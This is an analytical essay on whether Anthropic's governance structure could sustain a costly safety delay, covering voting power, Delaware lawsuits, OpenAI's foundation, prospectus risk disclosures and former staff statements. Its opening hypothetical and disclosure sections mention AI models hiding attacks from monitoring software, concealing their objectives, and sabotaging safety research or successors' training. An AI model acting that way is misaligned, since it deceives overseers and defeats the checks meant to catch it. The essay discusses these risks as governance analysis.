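Suppose Anthropic has a finished model that programmers badly want. Its testers find that the model can sometimes hide an attack from the software that monitors it, and the board votes to delay its release by three months. At the rough rate used earlier for a delay, Anthropic loses about $2.5 billion in revenue. Investors react to the news, and the share price falls 10%. The offering price values the company at about $1.4 trillion, so shareholders lose about $140 billion on paper, including about $2 billion for each founder.

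Public shareholders object first, but they can do very little. Even if they all voted to replace the three directors elected by the general vote, the founders' 50.1% would defeat them. The founders could also defeat a shareholder proposal demanding the release.

If the founders also want to release the model, they can fill three seats with directors who agree. The trust's four directors can still outvote those three, as long as all four seats are filled and all four directors vote to delay. The founders can't remove the trust's directors, but the trust can, so it could also end the delay by replacing them with less cautious ones.

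Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters. In the original design, by contrast, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The lawyers who helped set up the trust wrote that the required majority would grow over time and that Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

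This is better for safety than letting outside investors decide. Anthropic's staff know the technology, and many joined because they worry about it. But employees also lose money when the share price falls, and they may trust founders they see every week over a trustee they have never met. If the founders and most of the staff sincerely believed that a delay would give the lead to a careless competitor, the structure probably couldn't stop them from going ahead. Anthropic makes a version of that argument in its rewritten safety policy.

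Conversely, the founders could favour a delay while the trust's directors vote for release. A trust majority guarantees that people without shares choose most of the board, but not that they will be the most cautious people involved.

### Who could take the directors to court

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares are listed, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Any large pension fund could meet that test, and so could Amazon, because the test is based on shares owned rather than votes.

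Winning would be much harder, because directors meet their duty if they have no conflict of interest, inform themselves, and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. In the example, the board has a report from its testers about a model that evades monitoring. Shareholders could show that the delay was expensive, but they would have to show that no sensible person would have agreed to it. Their case would be stronger if a director stood to gain from the delay or the board had voted without reading the report.

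The same rule protects directors who release a dangerous model. A shareholder who cared about safety could sue them for neglecting the public benefit, but the court would show the directors the same deference. The hospital couldn't sue to enforce the balancing duty unless it owned enough shares, because directors of a public benefit corporation don't owe that duty to the people who are meant to benefit. It could still try to sue the company for its losses after an attack, but it would have difficulty proving whose model the criminals used.

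Shareholders can also sue a company that misled them when it sold its shares. This gives Anthropic a reason to disclose bad news, including the possibility that it will give up revenue for safety. If the company plainly warned investors that it might hold back its best model for months, they would have little basis for claiming that it had deceived them when it did so.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and it appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also order the company to hold back a model. On paper, this protects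 a decision to delay a release better than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' interests against the company's mission, and the two attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its commitments. But the foundation owns a large stake in the company, so its wealth depends on how the business performs, whereas Anthropic's trust has no stake in Anthropic.

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed, so this wasn't a clean test of safety against profit, but it showed that a board with the legal right to act can lose to employees and investors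 who threaten to leave. The newer commitments could also weaken. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. Fortune also covered a paper that judged Anthropic's structure to be the better model but did not claim that it solved the underlying conflict.

### What Anthropic told investors about danger and profit

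Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. They fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, though many of those pages cover ordinary matters such as competition and regulation.

Anthropic warned that models acting with increasing autonomy could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It added that its models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors.

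Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result. Directors on the hypothetical board could delay a model only for a fault that somebody finds, so every vote and veto in the structure would depend on the reports they receive. If the measurements get worse, those reports could be reassuring even when a model is more dangerous than the last one.

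Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that an insurance fund owned by the labs could run out of money in a large enough disaster.

Anthropic was less specific about the conflict between safety and profit. It told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose, that enforcing its rules against misuse could slow its growth, and that the data-retention terms on Claude Fable were an issue for the business. These are real costs, but investors can't tell from the disclosures how large a loss the directors would accept to prevent a given amount of harm.

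Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the risks of AI. He says that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that the company mostly treats aligning its models as routine engineering. He also thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" because it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

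Mowshowitz's complaint about the danger and Nolan's astonishment are compatible, because Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with the view of its chief executive, Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The words "could pose" would be just as true if the chance were one in a million. Still, Mowshowitz's summary understates the warning about concealment and measurement, which is concrete. A company trying only to sound normal would have left it out.

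His argument about the costs is stronger. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and imposed a data rule that it expected to reduce sales, and it could have said more about these decisions as evidence that it will accept losses. Saying so little could make the next sacrifice harder, because investors who expected a normal company will feel more aggrieved when it doesn't act like one.

Stronger words might not have changed the share price much. An investor who fears that Anthropic will lose customers can buy another company's shares, but one who fears that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by switching, because every other investment would be lost too. A delay can therefore lower Anthropic's share price far more easily than a small increase in the risk of extinction can.

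### What staff saw and what they predict

Several people who have worked at Anthropic have spoken publicly about these pressures or the danger. Some of their statements reveal much more than others about the company's decisions.

In September 2026, the month before the prospectus came out, Jacob Coxon resigned over the race between AI labs. He also said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners. That statement deserves particular weight because it weakens his own case and he had already given up the job, though one employee sees only part of a company.

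The two statements can both be true. A lab can run every test it has promised, publish the results on time and still contribute to a race that Coxon considers too dangerous. The problem would then be the pace that the labs set together, and an auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its own rules would find no violations. Coxon's objection is a judgment about where the race leads, and people who saw the same things inside Anthropic could reasonably disagree.

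Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, named commercial pressure as one reason that companies keep building more capable AI despite the danger. This is the most direct link that any of these people made between money and the pace of development. But he was describing companies in general, and his statement doesn't establish that Anthropic released a particular model early to please a customer or an investor.

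Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, endorsed the warning about risk. His support shows that serious concern isn't confined to people who have left. He knows the technical problems well, so his opinion on the forecast is informed. But his endorsement shouldn't count as a second account of commercial pressure, because it doesn't describe anything new that happened in a meeting or before a launch.

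Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society at large and within the organisation, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Unlike the others, he was describing something he had seen at work, but he didn't say what the pressure was or which decision it affected. He didn't mention revenue either, so the letter isn't proof that revenue overrode safety.

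Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI was more specific than any of these. He said his team had struggled to get computing power. Coxon reported no comparable failure at Anthropic. These accounts are therefore better evidence that insiders fear the race than that Anthropic has broken its own safety rules for money.

Anthropic's published reply to the argument about racing is that a lab which stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful competitors. It gave this reason when it rewrote its safety policy. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the danger is real, and it tells investors much the same in its prospectus. It disagrees with Coxon mainly about whether taking part makes the outcome better or worse. No one can settle that from inside a single company, because it depends on what the other labs would do if Anthropic slowed down.
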